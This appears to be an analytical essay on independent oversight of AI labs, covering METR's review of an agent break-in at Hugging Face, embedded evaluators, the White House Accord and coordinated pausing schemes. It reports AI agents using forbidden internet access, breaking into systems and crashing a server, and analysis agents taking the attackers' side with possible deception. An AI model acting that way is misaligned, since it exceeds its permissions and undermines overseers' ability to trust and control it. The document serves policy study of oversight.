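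OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

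The first transcripts came from about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. So a reviewer that can publish what it was unable to check has some leverage, because the company can avoid the criticism by providing more material.

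The three investigators had six days to review the evidence. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day just reading, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and adopted the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

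METR took no payment for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It has plenty of other money, having announced about $71 million in new commitments in August, according to its own list of updates. But it depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to be tactful even though it is financially independent. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

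OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators could say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported that it had not, except where the text indicated otherwise.

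The exclusions matter more than the redactions for a study of emergency stops. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. On 7 July, three days after the agents' activity crashed a server, OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments. The report records this decision, but the investigators could not assess it or determine whether OpenAI's later pauses were too broad or too late.

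A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked that outside investigators get the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The board cannot ground an aircraft, but the Department of Transportation must respond formally to its recommendations within 90 days. OpenAI used the outside investigators' findings in its own report but had no obligation to respond to them.

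### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An investigator who arrives after an accident sees only what the company has kept. Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. AI companies would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's and coordinate on checkpoints for more capable models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez. Sam Altman also committed OpenAI to the evaluators.

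Anthropic put the idea into practice on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

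Anthropic also plans two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists four qualities that Anthropic wants in an evaluator: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. The list includes no consequence for a company that ignores the findings. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Most importantly, a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, while METR can only publish its objections and hope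 that directors, customers or officials act on them.

Accenture meets the independence requirement less well than METR does. Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, the firm's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do careful work, but if it embarrassed Anthropic, it would risk losing the joint business as well as the evaluation fee.

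METR is allowed to publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. A decision to shut down a model seems to count as a practice, so METR could probably say that Anthropic had acted too late or without good reason. METR could judge the danger of the model better than the harm from shutting it down, because it can't look at customer data to see who relied on the model and for what. A hospital that lost a specialist tool, for example, would have to tell METR about it.

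### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on two accounts of the terms, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
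| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run only; a second study still under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR can choose what to look for within its one training run, which gives it a fair chance of finding something OpenAI missed. Apollo has some protection against censorship, because OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

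Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's, but they have much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

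The limits on whom assessors can talk to would matter a great deal after a disputed stop. The useful fact in July was that one team had seen forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in. An assessor who could talk only to approved colleagues might never have met anyone from that team, while one who could search internal messages could have found the warning.

Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside reviewers. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, employees will probably think of the dismissals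 when deciding whether to mention something to an assessor.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he notes that none of the four partners is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, including when those commitments call for a pause. OpenAI and Transluce intend to come closer to such a check in early 2027 with a study of about eight weeks, which would partly examine how test results influence release decisions. That study would still assess only whether OpenAI was right to proceed, and none of the announced assignments covers whether it was right to withdraw something.

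### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Companies must monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, both during training and in use. An internal team must check that the monitoring works and fix any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and ensure that someone deals with the problems.

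The fourth layer adds authority over managers, which embedded evaluators lack on their own. A board committee can question managers about an auditor's report, and the full board can dismiss those managers. But the committee belongs to the company, and the accord does not require the auditor to publish anything, so outsiders may not learn that the directors ignored a warning. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

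OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since presented its four outside assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. METR's work at Anthropic also fits the third layer, though it resulted from Amodei's earlier promise.

The quoted commitments concern whether controls are "operating as intended" and do not mention decisions to shut down a model. An auditor could reasonably criticise a shutdown triggered by a false reading from a faulty monitor, because the monitor would not have operated as intended. It would have much weaker grounds to object if the monitor worked and the managers overreacted. The accord's list of dangers to be controlled includes hacking and weapons, but not the loss of a service that people depend on.

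BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, made a similar complaint in June about the government's voluntary testing of models. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), the organisation argued that review lets people exchange information, while accountability also needs standards and a way to judge conduct against them. The organisation would benefit if AI companies adopted its kind of scheme. Still, its advertising division has a sanction that the accord lacks. It can refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission when an advertiser refuses to follow its decision. AI companies could agree in advance to a similar referral if they disregarded an auditor, though the check would then depend partly on law.

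### Coordinated pausing

A reviewer can tell a developer that stopping would be right, but the developer may still expect to lose customers to a rival. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett and published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme to address this. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies other developers, who pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place. Work resumes only after the models meet agreed safety thresholds, and another failed test restarts the process.

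The notice can be valuable even without the shared pause. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face, and no agreement required Anthropic to look.

A hypothetical example with two developers shows why notice may not be enough to make both pause. Pausing costs a developer 10, while continuing carries an expected loss of 20 from an accident. If only one pauses, business worth 30 moves to the other.

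| | The other developer pauses | The other developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Result if this developer pauses | −10 | −40 |
| Result if this developer continues | +10 | −20 |

Both developers would be better off pausing together, at −10 each, than continuing together, at −20 each. But each does 20 better by continuing, whatever the other does. A shared pause is therefore stable only if a developer that breaks it faces a penalty of more than 20. Alaga and Schuett's four versions differ mainly in where that penalty would come from.

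| Version | How it works | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself after a failed test | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under set conditions | Reputation with the other members, and any penalties in the agreement |
| Single auditor | One auditor tests all the members' models, and a failure by any of them pauses them all | The agreement, plus an auditor who can report a breach |
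| Legal duty | The law requires tests, and a pause after a failure | Regulators and courts |

Public pressure is the easiest check to arrange, but it works only if the public knows that a model failed. The developer usually controls that information and has good reason to understate the failure. The effect of pressure also depends on a company's reputation, so a firm that sells mainly to other businesses may care less than one with a famous chatbot. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request suggests that a powerful official can be more persuasive than general disapproval.

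A collective agreement needs a common trigger, which developers' individual policies do not provide. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies, eight of which included conditions for halting development. The policies covered different dangers. Meta's dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's also included loss of control. The same test result could stop work at one company but require no action under another's rules. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause.

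Members would also have to know that the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators could be most useful here, because someone with access to a company's internal systems can see whether a training run is still going. An evaluator could publicly confirm that a run had stopped without revealing how the company trains its models.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not the single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version because the companies have not agreed to pause in response to its findings. Confidentiality would also be an obstacle. Clubic reports that the METR team at Anthropic is closed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The barrier protects trade secrets, but it could also keep the team from warning a competitor whose models pose the same danger. A pausing agreement would need an exception that let the auditor disclose the nature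 of the danger and nothing else.

### The competition-law objection

Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as one of the main obstacles. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. A promise by the leading AI companies to delay their next models could look like such an agreement, since customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would spend less on competing with each other.

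A safety motive may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price argued before the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different if they paused only after a failed test and only for as long as the repair took. European law is somewhat more flexible and can exempt a restriction that is indispensable to a benefit consumers share, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualifies.

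The risk under competition law is lowest when each developer decides alone, because the law against collusion applies only to agreements. However, this approach also has the weakest enforcement. A legal duty avoids the problem too, since companies do not conspire merely by obeying the same statute.

A single auditor can keep competitors from exchanging plans directly, but they would still have agreed to stop together. They could describe the agreement to the US Justice Department beforehand and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply would be reassuring, but private customers could still bring claims. Companies can still warn each other about a security flaw without promising to delay anything.

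### One mistake, several pauses

A shared pause can also spread one developer's error to the rest. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a harmless model is dangerous. If any one developer's mistaken conclusion stops all four, and the errors are independent, each developer's yearly chance of a needless pause rises from 10% to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

The same rule also makes developers much less likely to miss a real danger. If all four models have a dangerous capability and each developer has a 60% chance of finding it, at least one will find it 97% of the time. The scheme could require a second, independent test of the same model before the other developers stop. If that test were equally accurate, the chance of a needless shared pause would fall to about 4%, but the chance of catching a real danger would fall to 83%. That 14-point drop would be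 hard to justify for a capability that could kill many people.

A better compromise may be for the other developers to pause for a few days while someone repeats the test, and to resume if the repeat doesn't confirm the danger. The company that raised the alarm would stay paused until it understood the result. This limits the disruption from a false alarm without leaving everyone exposed to the possible danger during the check.

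Repeating the test helps little if the test is badly designed. With a single auditor, one flawed evaluation could halt four companies or lead them all to miss the same danger. The members could reduce that risk by having a different organisation design the second test, but this would take more time and require giving another outsider access.

The damage from a shared mistake also depends on what the companies pause. Alaga and Schuett's scheme covers research and development, so customers could usually keep the models they already have. If developers extended it to models on sale, a hospital with a backup supplier could lose both suppliers on the same day.
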